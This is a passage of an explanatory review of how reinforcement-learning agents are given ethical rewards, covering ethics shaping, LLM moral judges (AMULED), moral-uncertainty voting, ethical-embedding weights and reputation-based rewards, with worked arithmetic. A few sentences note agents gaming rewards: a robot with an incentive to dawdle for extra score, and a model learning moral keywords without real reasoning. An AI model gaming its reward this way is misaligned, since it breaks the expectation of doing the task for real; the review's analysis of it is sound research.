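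Public discussion of such choices often refers to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether to cause one harm to prevent another. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that this focus distracts from design choices in how autonomous cars learn, many of which matter far more morally. For example, a driver who sees a cat ahead would normally brake, but Wu and Lin's car can't, so it sometimes has to choose between hitting the cat and crashing. Giving the car a brake would remove many of these dilemmas without requiring anyone to assign a value to a cat's life.

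### Picking people up

"Driving and Rescuing" uses a similar road, with elderly people in place of the cats. The car rescues a person by driving through their position, and the pick-up takes no time. Since the car only drives forwards, it can't return to the same person for another bonus, as the robot might have done with a crying baby.

The car gives up more reward to rescue a person than to spare a cat, because fewer moves achieve a rescue. When a cat lies ahead of a car in one of the inner lanes, two of the three moves avoid it, but only one move reaches a waiting person. Suppose the left-hand lane in the situation above is now empty. The car can spare the cat by moving left, giving up only the 0.5 it would have earned by going straight. If there is instead an elderly person in the right-hand lane, where the risk of a collision is still one in four, the empty left-hand lane doesn't help,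 and the rescue bonus still has to exceed 5.5.

The car also has to choose between its duty and a collision more often when it rescues people than when it avoids cats. It can avoid a cat by moving into either of two lanes, but only one lane leads to a stranded person. If traffic blocks each lane a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the car faces this choice in a sixteenth of its encounters with cats and a quarter of its rescues.

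Planning ahead helps less here than in the room of babies, where the babies stayed on fixed squares. The car doesn't detect a person two lanes away, so it can prepare for a rescue only once the person is in its own lane or the next one.

Wu and Lin again report curves averaged over 150 runs, with no table. The car with ethics shaping rescued significantly more people than the car without it. Its cumulative reward was slightly lower, and the two cars had similar numbers of collisions. The simulated people had more collisions in this task than in the task with the cats, which Wu and Lin consider unavoidable for anyone who rescues more people.

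They attribute the lower reward to the lane changes that rescues require. This is plausible, but the curves aren't precise enough to confirm it. The task reward penalizes only collisions, by 20 each, and lane changes, by 0.5 each, so any difference between the two cars must come from these. Four extra lane changes per episode would lower the reward by 2, but so would an average of one extra collision every ten episodes, and a difference that small could be hard to see on a graph. It matters a great deal whether rescues led to extra steering or occasional crashes, and a table of averages would have let readers work out which.

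The trade-off became obvious when Dubey and colleagues later rebuilt this task with a larger bonus, set by hand at 400 for each rescue. Their car went to pick up the elderly people but had too many collisions.

The same movement also has opposite effects in the two tasks, because driving through a cat's position injures the cat but driving through an elderly person's position rescues the person. Yet the cats in the first task were supposed to represent, among others, elderly people with dementia. If the two trained cars swapped tasks, and the state described cats and people in the same way, the car trained to rescue people would steer towards every cat it could reach, and the car trained to spare cats would steer round every person who needed a lift.

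The experiments show that ethics shaping can push a car away from an object or pull it towards one. This is a reasonable test of the algorithm, but it shows much less about rescue. A real car would have to slow down, stop in moving traffic and wait while a confused person got in, and each of these actions could endanger the passenger and the drivers behind. If stopping took ten steps, the car would also need a way to weigh that delay, but the task reward has no term for lost time.

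### Do penalties make learning less dangerous?

Dangerous exploration is the harm an agent does while it tries out actions to learn their effects. The number of unethical decisions fell in all three tasks, and Wu and Lin infer from this that ethics shaping reduces dangerous exploration.

A lower total doesn't mean that exploration was safer. A learner without ethics shaping has no reason to stop hitting cats, so it keeps hitting them throughout the experiment. Suppose it hits one cat per episode for 4,000 episodes, while a second learner hits one per episode for the first 400 and none after that. The second learner's total is 90% lower, but it was just as dangerous as the first while it was still learning.

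The car also learns slowly from the penalty. In the situation with one cat and two cars, suppose the car's estimate of the value of driving straight starts at zero, the penalty for hitting the cat is 8 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the car hits the cat, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards −7.5. The estimate falls below −5, the value of moving right, after eleven hits, and the car may need another eleven for each new arrangement of the traffic.

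Some of the harm doesn't depend on the penalty. Wu and Lin's agent explores by sometimes making a random move. If it does so on 10% of its steps, and one of the three moves hits the cat, even a perfectly trained car hits the cat in about 3% of such encounters. Only reducing the random exploration would lower this rate.

A car's most dangerous mistakes are collisions. The two learners did not differ significantly in the number of collisions in "Driving and Avoiding", and they differed little in "Driving and Rescuing". In the rescue task, the unethical decision is usually to drive past somebody. A bonus can reduce the number of people left behind, but it doesn't make the car's experiments with steering safer.

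The human data could have prevented many of the early hits, because they were available before training began. When an untrained car rates all three moves equally, it drives over the cat a third of the time, and ethics shaping has no effect until the car receives the penalty. Griffith and colleagues' Advise, which multiplies the agent's policy by the human one, would lower that probability to 0.3% on the first encounter, given the two records above. Shielding, which Dubey and colleagues list among the methods that prevent unsafe actions during learning, could rule out driving straight before the car hits its first cat. However, somebody would have to specify beforehand that hitting cats is unsafe and what the car should do when every other lane is blocked.

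## The same tasks with a language model as moral judge

Ethics shaping needs records of people acting in the robot's room or on the car's road, and Wu and Lin had to generate those records with rules. Dubey and colleagues, of ETH Zürich, replaced the records with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. Their method, AMULED ("Addressing Moral Uncertainty with Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making"), describes each situation to the model in words and turns its answers about each possible move into a reward.

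Dubey and colleagues posted a preprint in February 2025 and revised it that October. *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026), the journal version, adds tables with the average result of every variant.

### Five opinions on every move

The robot and the car first learn only their tasks, using proximal policy optimisation, a method that makes small, direct changes to a neural network's action probabilities. After 500,000 training steps, the resulting base policy fetches the milk or avoids other cars and ignores everything else.

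Fine-tuning then starts from a copy of the base policy. A program turns the current state into text, such as the positions of the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby. The prompt lists the possible moves and tells the language model to reason from one of five moral outlooks: consequentialist (results matter), deontological (duties and rules), virtue (good character), care (relationships and empathy) or social justice (fairness). The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability for each move, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Five prompts produce five such lists, and a combination rule merges them into one score for each move. The robot then receives

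reward for move a = combined score of a − λ × D(new policy, base policy)

where D is the KL divergence. Wu and Lin used this divergence to set the size of the ethical reward. Here it charges the robot for departing from what it learned first, and λ sets the price.

Dubey and colleagues found the best balance at λ = 2.5. Suppose the base robot is equally likely to go up or right, and fine-tuning makes it go up 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37, so the penalty at this λ is 0.92 per step. If the base robot had gone right 95% of the time, the same new policy would incur a penalty of 5.94 per step. A combined score never exceeds 1, so a robot that strongly favors one action is much harder to change than one that doesn't, regardless of how that action affects the babies.

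The formula no longer contains the task reward. Only the penalty for departing from the base policy and a prompt that asks for the milk "as quickly as possible" keep the robot on task. The scores are never negative, so each extra move adds to the total. At an average score of 0.7, fourteen moves add up to 9.8 and twenty to 14, before discounting and the penalty. If the episode ends when the robot reaches the milk, the robot has some incentive to take longer.

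AMULED uses the language model only during training. The finished robot is an ordinary neural network that no longer calls the language model, so AMULED doesn't slow it down.

### Why the scores of rival theories don't add up

Moral uncertainty, which AMULED is named for, is the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) brought this problem into reinforcement learning. In the paper, each theory has a credence, the degree of belief in it, and a function that scores every action by that theory's standards. An obvious approach is to multiply each score by its theory's credence and use the total as the reward.

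They test this on versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit, say, five people unless the agent throws a switch, which sends it into one bystander. Under a utilitarian theory, everyone who gets hurt counts, so throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under a deontological theory, only harm the agent causes counts, so the scores are −1 and 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the switch totals −1 and doing nothing totals −2.5, so the agent throws the switch. But the designer could just as well have written the deontological scores as −10 and 0, since they express the same preferences. The switch then totals −5.5, and the agent does nothing. The agent's choice therefore depends on the units the designer picks, and no fact determines how many utilitarian units one deontological unit is worth.

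In the extreme case, a theory that hardly anyone believes can decide everything. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls such outcomes "fanatical".

Ecoffet and Lehman instead propose "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. In their "Nash voting", each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, a separate learner casts them on its behalf, and the votes are weighted by the theory's credence. This removes the effect of the units, but also that of the stakes. In a single trolley problem, both learners cast all their votes for their favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether the trolley threatens two people or two hundred. Nash voting also misses compromises. In one version of the problem, the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley into two people, or push a large man in front of it. Diverting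 is both theories' second choice if more than two people are on the main track, but Nash voting almost never picks it.

"Variance voting" repairs both faults. It takes the Q-values learned for each theory, subtracts their average, divides by their typical spread and weights the result by credence. But an option that nobody would choose can now change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" button, which the utilitarian theory scores at −300 and the deontological one at −10. In a simplified version with one situation and five people on the track, the two theories have equal influence at equal credence without the button. The button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the gap between −1 and −5 becomes tiny after the division. The agent then needs a credence of about 89% in utilitarianism before it throws the switch.

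Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, implies that a deterministic voting method can't always respect unanimous preferences and also ignore irrelevant options, unless a single voter dictates the result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids exchange rates by ranking the theories and always giving priority to the higher-ranked one. Theories of equal rank still need another tie-breaker.

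AMULED puts the moral outlooks on the same scale by giving each one exactly one unit of belief to divide among the moves. This stops any outlook from dominating by assigning very large numbers, but the scores no longer show how much is at stake. Driving straight on an empty road might score 0.9, and so might rescuing a stranded person. The scale also suits some outlooks better than others. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong don't. Rating one move slightly above another makes sense for a consequentialist, but a deontological ban becomes a low probability, which four favourable opinions can outweigh.

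### Moral outlooks as sensors

Dubey and colleagues merge the five lists with a method that Fuyuan Xiao published in 2019 for combining readings from several sensors. It gives more weight to sensors that agree with the others, adjusts for how certain each reading is, and then sharpens the result.

In an example with two moral outlooks, the car can drive straight on or move towards a stranded person at some risk of a crash. With the deontological prompt, the language model gives 0.99 to driving straight and 0.01 to the rescue. With the care prompt, it gives 0.10 to driving straight and 0.90 to the rescue.

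The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures their disagreement:

JS = H(average of the two lists) − ½ H(first list) − ½ H(second list)

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero for complete certainty and grows as the probabilities become more equal. Here JS is 0.50, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to a maximum of 0.69. Each outlook's weight is inversely proportional to its average distance from the others. With only two outlooks, these distances are the same, so the weights are equal.

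The rule then multiplies each weight by e^H, where H is the entropy, so the less certain outlook gains weight. The entropies are 0.056 for the deontological list and 0.325 for the care list, so after rescaling their weights are 0.43 and 0.57. The weighted average is 0.485 for going straight and 0.515 for the rescue.

The last step uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can assign belief to a set of possibilities ("left or right, I can't tell which") as well as to single ones. The prompts cover only beliefs in single moves, so this feature goes unused, and Dempster's rule reduces to squaring the average beliefs and rescaling them, which gives 0.47 for straight and 0.53 for the rescue. The alternatives that Dubey and colleagues tested would give different answers.

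| Method | Straight | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| AMULED's rule | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Highest belief, rescaled | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| One vote per outlook | tie | tie |

The average favours driving straight on, while AMULED's rule favours the rescue because it discounts the deontological outlook's judgement as too certain. Discounting certainty has some merit when the source is a language model, since Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that such models tend to be overconfident. It is harder to defend as a moral principle, because an outlook built on firm prohibitions will often be certain and loses influence for that reason.

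With five outlooks, disagreement matters more. If four return identical lists and the fifth differs, the fifth's average distance is four times theirs, and its weight before the certainty adjustment is 1/17, or about 6%, instead of an equal 20%. The rule therefore departs from proportional say, under which a theory doesn't lose influence by being in a minority. Reducing the outlier's weight works well for thermometers, since one that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a dissenting moral outlook may be the only one that covers a broken promise or an unfair risk.

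The final step now raises the average to the fifth power. A lead of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.88 to 0.12, so the outcome is often close to a majority vote.

### A smaller room, and a hand-written reward that wins

Dubey and colleagues shrank the room to 8 by 8 squares, with five crying babies and six sleeping ones. The shortest route takes 14 moves. Unlike Wu and Lin's robot, this one receives the positions of the nearest baby of each kind, and the prompt changes once no crying babies are left, so the robot has less reason to return to a baby it has comforted.

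They compared AMULED with three other policies. The first, the base policy, had no ethical reward. The second used a hand-written reward that added 1 for comforting a crying baby and subtracted 1 for waking a sleeping one. The third used "human" feedback from simulated people who followed rules, as in Wu and Lin's experiments. Each variant ran 50 times.

| Policy | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken |
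|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hand-written reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| "Human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

The hand-written reward is perfect on every measure, and it took two numbers to write. AMULED comes close. Dubey and colleagues' headline figure, 63.1% more crying babies comforted, compares AMULED with "human" feedback, which did worse on this measure than the robot with no ethics at all. Compared with the base policy, the gain is about 23%. The clear improvement is in sleeping babies, where AMULED woke 84% fewer than the base policy. (The abstract also describes AMULED's route as 5.1% longer, but the table shows that it was shorter than the "human" feedback robot's by that amount.)

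If the babies were placed at random, a shortest route would cross about one crying baby and 1.3 sleeping ones. The base robot crossed four crying babies and nearly four sleeping ones. The robot trained with the hand-written reward reached all five crying babies and no sleeping ones without any extra moves, which random layouts would seldom allow. The babies must therefore have been placed along the routes, so that a robot could help the crying ones and avoid the sleeping ones without taking a longer path. The task tests whether a robot can find that path, but it doesn't test whether the robot would give anything up to help.

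AMULED sometimes missed that path because its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, made spatial errors. The model would write that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it conflicted with its moral aims, then choose to go right anyway to get closer to the milk. Going up would have brought the robot just as close without waking anyone. The moral statement was fine, but the robot's reward comes from the probabilities at the end of the answer. The larger GPT-4o handled the geometry better when Dubey and colleagues gave it a similar prompt.

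They also tried Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1 as judges. All four models date from July 2024, several generations ago, so these errors are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. The robot took 20 steps on average to reach the milk when the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, was the judge. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in balancing the task against ethics. The incentive to dawdle is another possible cause.

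### Fewer crashes per rescue

The second task is the five-lane road with stranded elderly people, and it lasts 300 steps. The car senses the same six distances to nearby cars and stranded people as Wu and Lin's car. The hand-written reward is 400 for each rescue and 20 for each step in the same lane.

| Policy | Collisions | Lane changes | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
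| Hand-written reward | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| "Human" feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

In this task the duties do conflict, and AMULED handles the conflict much better than the other two approaches to ethics. Compared with the base policy, it rescued 7.7 more people and had one more collision. "Human" feedback led to 3.9 more rescues and 3.1 more collisions, and the hand-written reward to 13.2 more rescues and 11.5 more collisions. Dubey and colleagues conclude that AMULED manages the trade-offs best. They report that it rescued 2.4% fewer people than the hand-written reward, but that figure is for lane changes, and the correct one is 29%.

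The comparison includes only one hand-written reward, so it is less fair to such rewards than it looks. Relative to the base policy, the extra rescues added 13.2 × 400 = 5,280 and the extra lane changes lost 150.9 × 20 = 3,018, so frantic driving scored higher. With a bonus of 200, it would have scored lower than the base policy's calm driving, even before counting the crashes. Testing bonuses between zero and 400 would show whether some simple reward matches AMULED. Without that test, the result shows only that a language model can beat a badly chosen bonus, which is still useful to a designer who doesn't know which bonus to choose.

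### What the outlooks and the combination rule contribute

Dubey and colleagues also trained policies on each outlook alone. In the room of babies, the care outlook did as well as all five together, with 5.0 babies comforted and 0.6 woken. On the road, virtue, care and social justice rescued about as many people as AMULED, but each outlook alone caused more collisions, from 3.5 with care to 8.7 with consequentialism. The consequentialist car changed lanes less than even the base policy and crashed more than four times as often as AMULED, evidently because it stayed in its lane and hit the cars ahead.

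A prompt that only told the model to behave as a moral agent also did badly, with 7.4 collisions on the road and three babies woken in the room.

Combining five answers clearly made the car safer, but moral diversity may not be the reason. If a model sometimes misjudges distances, five differently worded prompts will produce different mistakes, and combining the answers will cancel some of them. Five rewordings of the care prompt might have worked just as well. Testing them would show how much of the benefit came from using several moral outlooks and how much came from asking several times.

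AMULED's elaborate rule added little beyond a plain vote. Voting led to significantly fewer lane changes, and its 2.5 collisions and 13.5 rescues didn't differ significantly from AMULED's results. In the room of babies, voting and AMULED didn't differ significantly on any measure. Averaging matched AMULED on collisions and rescues and changed lanes far less, but it woke 1.5 sleeping babies compared with AMULED's 0.6. Its weaker signal may explain this. When the outlooks favor one move by 0.6 to 0.4, averaging gives that move an advantage of 0.2, AMULED's rule gives it 0.77 and a vote gives it 1. If the penalty for departing from the base policy stays the same, averaging changes the agent's behavior least.

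Dubey and colleagues write that their rule performs best overall on most metrics, and that GPT-4o-mini was the best judge. In the driving task, the large Llama model had the same 2.0 collisions as GPT-4o-mini and less than half the lane changes, and its 12.2 rescues weren't significantly fewer.

### A general method with a prompt for each task

Dubey and colleagues call their ethical layer "task-agnostic". The room and road tasks do share the same descriptions of the five outlooks, the same combination rule and the same fine-tuning procedure, but each task has its own description of the situation, which includes a good deal of ethical content.

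In the room task, Dubey and colleagues tell the model that reaching a sleeping baby "will disturb and wake up that baby" and that reaching a crying one will pacify it, and they ask it to consider these effects when it chooses. In the driving task, the prompt makes avoiding collisions the primary objective and states the consequences in advance. One sample prompt describes a car one unit away in the left lane, "which will make you collide", and a stranded person three units away in the same lane, whom the agent could rescue. AMULED's low number of collisions is therefore partly a result of telling the model to avoid them. The model also doesn't have to work out the geometry from the driving prompt, as it did incorrectly in the room of babies.

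Like Wu and Lin, the designers foresaw both ethical problems in each task, but they no longer had to choose the numbers. They wrote "disturb", "pacify" and "rescue", and the model turned the words into scores. This helps in the driving task, where a bonus of 400 went wrong.

The larger potential benefit is that a language model might recognise a harm that nobody pointed out. Its training text mentions wet floors and wounded cats, so it might recognise that hitting a cat is harmful even if the designer only lists the cat among the objects on the road. Neither experiment tests this. A direct test would add such an object to the description without comment and count how often the trained car hits it. The car would also need to perceive the object, because the six distances it receives cover only cars and stranded people.

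Nobody has asked people whether they approve of what the robot and the car do. Dubey and colleagues check the behaviour against their rule-generated "human" baseline and describe this as a technical validation. They propose studies with ordinary participants and ethicists, and recommend the method for routine, low-stakes uses such as kitchen assistants.

### Other judges and other agents

Most related work from 2025 and 2026 trains agents that are themselves language models, so the judge can read the agent's reasoning as well as its choice. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains such an agent on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The agent's reward is its winnings plus half of a 0-to-4 score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives its moral reasoning. The score depends on whether the reasoning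 is consistent with duty-based ethics, how good the argument is, and whether it supports the move, with a deduction for gaming the score. Checking whether the argument supports the move might have caught GPT-4o-mini's advice to walk right into the baby.

In the 2025 preprint *MoralReason*, An and Du teach language models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists, starting from 680 ambiguous scenarios. They reward a model for making the expected decision and for using certain keywords in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this may not fully capture moral nuance. A model could presumably learn to use the right keywords without doing the reasoning.

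AMULED asks one model to judge from five moral outlooks. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, instead combines the judgments of several models, weighting each model by its reliability. This would help correct for one model's blind spots, but it would help less with those that all the models share.

A judge can also teach an agent reasons instead of scoring its moves. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) learns from a moral judge which facts create which duties. The judge's feedback doesn't shape how the agent carries out those duties, though the paper proposes learning that from feedback too. Such an agent could report that it changed lanes because someone was stranded, whereas AMULED discards the language model's written reasons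 and keeps only the scores.

All these methods depend on the quality of the judge, which researchers have rarely measured. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* states that its judge has not been validated against human moral judgements.

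## The public civility game: how large an ethical reward must be

Dubey and colleagues used a language model to assign numbers to moral judgements, and Wu and Lin tried scale factors until they found good ones. In a small enough world, a designer can instead calculate how large the ethical reward must be. On the road with the sleeping cat, comparing two routes gave a break-even penalty of about 1.54. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed how to make this comparison for every possible policy at once, and proved that under certain conditions the resulting reward makes ethical behaviour the agent's best option. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, calls this the environment designer's approach, because the designer sets the rewards so that behaving well is in the agent's own interest and does not change the learning algorithm.

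### Rubbish in the way

The public civility game is a test case set on a small grid. Two agents start side by side, each heading for its own destination. Only the left-hand agent learns, and a piece of rubbish blocks its path. At each step this agent can move forward, left or right, or push the rubbish in one of those directions. Throwing the rubbish aside is quicker than taking it to a bin but may hit the other agent. That agent walks straight ahead, though half the time it stands still on its first move. The task reward is 20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other move.

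To turn civility into a reward, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first define a moral value as a set of norms and a set of scores for actions. The norms prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and the scores range from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The scores cover good acts beyond duty, such as charity, which a list of obligations and prohibitions would leave out. Civility has one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with the rubbish, and putting the rubbish in the bin scores 1.

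The ethical reward subtracts 1 for each broken norm and adds the score of each praiseworthy act. An act that is blameworthy but permitted gets 0, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't want to restrict the agent further. In the game, the agent gets −1 for hitting the other agent, +1 for using the bin and 0 for leaving the rubbish where it hurts nobody.

Adding penalties and bonuses together could let an agent offset a violation with good deeds. If hitting somebody allowed it to bin two extra pieces of rubbish, it would gain 2 and lose 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one policy breaks no norms and earns the most praise possible. They call this condition "ought implies can", after a principle in ethics.

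### The smallest weight that works

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the task return and the ethical return separate, so that the designer can decide how to compare them. Suppose policy A has a task return of 18 and an ethical return of −1, while policy B has 15 and 0. If the designer multiplies the ethical return by a weight w and adds it to the task return, A totals 18 − w and B totals 15, so B scores higher only if w exceeds 3.

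With a weight of 2, A totals 16 and B totals 15, so a perfectly trained agent would break the norm every time. The penalty would lower its total without changing its behaviour. With a weight of 100, A totals −82 and B still totals 15, so the best policy is the same as with a weight of 3.1.

Now add a policy C that breaks the norm half as often as A, with a task return of 17.5 and an ethical return of −0.5. C beats A once the weight exceeds 1, and B beats C only once it exceeds 5. The minimum weight has gone up from 3 to 5 because of a policy that is less harmful than A. In general, B is the best policy only if, for every unethical rival,

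w > (task return the rival gains over B) / (ethical return the rival loses)

A rival that breaks the norm on one trip in a hundred and gains 0.5 by doing so raises the minimum weight to 50. Rare violations can therefore be the hardest to deter, because their expected penalty is so small.

Because checking every rival separately would take too long, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one weighting of the two returns. If C's task return were only 16, no weight would make it the best of the three, and the designer could ignore it. An existing algorithm, convex hull value iteration, finds the hull by updating a set of return pairs for each state instead of a single number. The designer then takes the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which their totals are equal. Any weight above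 that is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this step of turning two rewards into one the ethical embedding.

The hull of the public civility game contains three policies. The "regimented" one obeys the norm but doesn't always use the bin.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best policy if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
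| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

These returns are small because the discount factor is 0.7. The unethical agent throws the rubbish aside at once and hits the other agent half the time, and its returns fit a trip of four actions. The ethical agent's returns fit a trip of six actions. The regimented agent's returns fit an even mix of five-action trips that skip the bin and six-action trips that use it.

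The bonus for using the bin arrives on the fifth action, so discounting reduces it to 0.7⁴, or 0.24, of its full value. Without discounting, the same three behaviours would need a weight of only about 1.3. Most of the weight of 7 therefore compensates for discounting rather than reflecting how bad it is to hit somebody with rubbish.

To test the result, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations. Its returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. They describe this as the expected result, and it mainly confirms the arithmetic. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, used ethical rewards of 10 and −10 and got a minimum weight of 0.7. The two results are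 equivalent because the weight multiplies the ethical rewards, so larger rewards need a smaller weight. Rodríguez Soto's thesis also applies the method to a conversational agent that has to collect as many survey answers as possible while treating users with respect, and reports that the agent learned to do both.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers any environment that has finitely many states and actions and in which ought implies can. In such an environment, there is a weight at which every best policy is "ethical-optimal", meaning it breaks no norms, earns the most praise possible, and does the task as well as those two conditions allow.

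In the proof, every unethical policy earns less ethical return than the ethical ones, so a large enough weight on that return makes its total return lower than theirs. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest required weight, and any weight above it works for all of them. With infinitely many policies, the required weight might grow without limit, because some policies could violate the ethical rules ever more rarely for a similar gain.

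Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) acknowledge a well-known weakness of weighted sums in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. Some sensible compromises between two objectives are not on the convex hull, so no weight will produce them. This doesn't affect the theorem, because an ethical policy has the highest possible ethical return, which places it at one end of the hull.

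The guarantee depends on the ethical reward being right. If the designer forgot to include the cat in the reward, the optimal policy will run over it. Vishwanath and colleagues argue in their review that researchers should now accept that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and should concentrate on how to represent ethics in those objectives and constraints.

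The "ought implies can" condition is also demanding, because the 2022 version counts a policy as ethical only if it never breaks a norm. Wu and Lin's car couldn't meet this standard, since it sometimes detects a cat too late to avoid it. The earlier version requires only the smallest normative penalty that any policy can achieve, so it would allow for unavoidable accidents.

Calculating the weight requires more than the theorem does, because the designer has to know every state, every action and the probability of every outcome, and decide where the agent may start. The dissertation *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies the same algorithm to a task on a bridge, with one ethical reward for not pushing people and another for rescuing them. In this task, a weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same state, but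 ethical behaviour from every state required 3.56. An agent trained with the smaller weight could behave well from its usual starting point but badly if something put it in an unfamiliar state.

Finally, the theorem describes the best policy, so it helps only if the agent learns that policy. It also doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning.

### Five agents and a donation box

The 2023 paper extends the method to several agents that gather apples to survive and share a donation box. Each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so the aim becomes a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The exact calculation works only for small versions of this game. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a search that can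 handle a larger grid but offers no proof.

The game has five agents, each of which needs 40 apples to survive a season of 500 steps. An efficient agent succeeds in picking up an apple 85% of the time, and an inefficient one 15%. Agents earn 1 for each apple they collect, and lose 1 for each apple they donate and for each step they spend below 40 apples. An agent that has enough apples also gets an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one from the box. Since the reward for donating is smaller than the penalty for taking, an agent with plenty of apples can't profit by taking them out of the box and donating them again.

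Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first trained the agents with an algorithm that puts the ethical return strictly first, and used the result as a reference. They then set the weight on the ethical reward to 5, halfway between 0 and 10, and trained the agents again. If the agents' combined ethical return came within 4 of the reference, they tried a smaller weight. Otherwise they tried a larger one, halving the interval each time. After six training runs, the search gave a weight of 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and 1.72 for a group with four.

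When new agents were trained with these weights, every agent survived in 100% of episodes in the first group and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% without an ethical reward. A donation reduces an agent's reward by 1 and adds 0.7 times the weight, so it increases the agent's immediate reward only if the weight is above about 1.43. Both weights are above this threshold. The first weight in the search, 5, reduced the agents' task returns and only marginally improved their ethical returns. In theory, a weight far above the minimum leaves the best policy unchanged. However, these agents learn with neural networks that only approximate the best policy, and a very large ethical reward can obscure the differences between good and bad ways of gathering apples.

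Survival rates also don't measure how well the weakest agent did. In the group with four efficient agents, the inefficient one had an average task return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 in the reference run, probably because it waited longer for its apples. The efficient agents' average return rose slightly. The search compared only the group's total ethical return, so it couldn't detect these changes.

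### A reputation that multiplies the reward

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) penalizes violations without adding an ethical reward. It gives the agent a reputation, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the agent has recently followed the norms, and multiplies the task reward by this number.

HAVA, short for "Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment", distinguishes two kinds of norm. Safety and legal norms are written rules, and if the agent chooses an action that they forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. Social norms come from data about how people behave. The agent can break these, but its reputation suffers. If ρ is the current reputation, the next one is

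min{ρ + α(e^ρ − 1) + 0.001, δ}

where δ is 1 if the latest action followed all the norms and falls to 0 as the action departs further from them. Reputation can therefore collapse in one step, but it recovers gradually, at a speed set by α. With α = 10, recovery from 0 to 1 takes four good actions, and with α = 0.1 it takes 45. The reputation multiplies positive rewards by ρ and negative ones by 2 − ρ, so a cost of 1 becomes a cost of 2 when the reputation is 0. The agent's state includes its reputation, so it can learn how much a past violation still matters.

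HAVA still needs tuning. In a small grid where people are expected to keep off the lawn, the agent gets 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for every other move. With α = 10, a route across the lawn is worth 86, because the agent regains its reputation before it collects the 100, while the path around the lawn is worth 67. With α = 5, the same route across is worth 15, but a less offensive one across the lawn is still worth 75. The path around becomes the best only when α is 1.2 or lower. Its value stays at 67 whatever α is, so a designer can keep lowering α until the agent stops crossing the lawn.

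Multiplication has an advantage over a fixed penalty because doubling every task reward also doubles the value of every route, so the best route stays the best. On the road with the cat, the fixed penalty had to double when the delivery reward did. But an agent's reputation matters only while it still has rewards to collect, so a violation after the last one goes unpunished.

Varys and colleagues tested HAVA in SUMO, a traffic simulator. A car has to cross a busy junction from west to east and give way to a vehicle coming from the north. It adjusts its speed about 220 times and earns more reward for going fast. The written rules are a speed limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's own model of safe driving. The social norm is a range of speeds that a neural network learned from simulated human drivers. A car that strays more than 1 km/h outside this range loses its whole reputation.

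| Driver | Time steps to cross |
|---|---|
| Simulated people | 217–225 |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | about 225 |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 or 10 | about 200 |
| Written rules only | about 150 |
| Learned norms only | about 160 |

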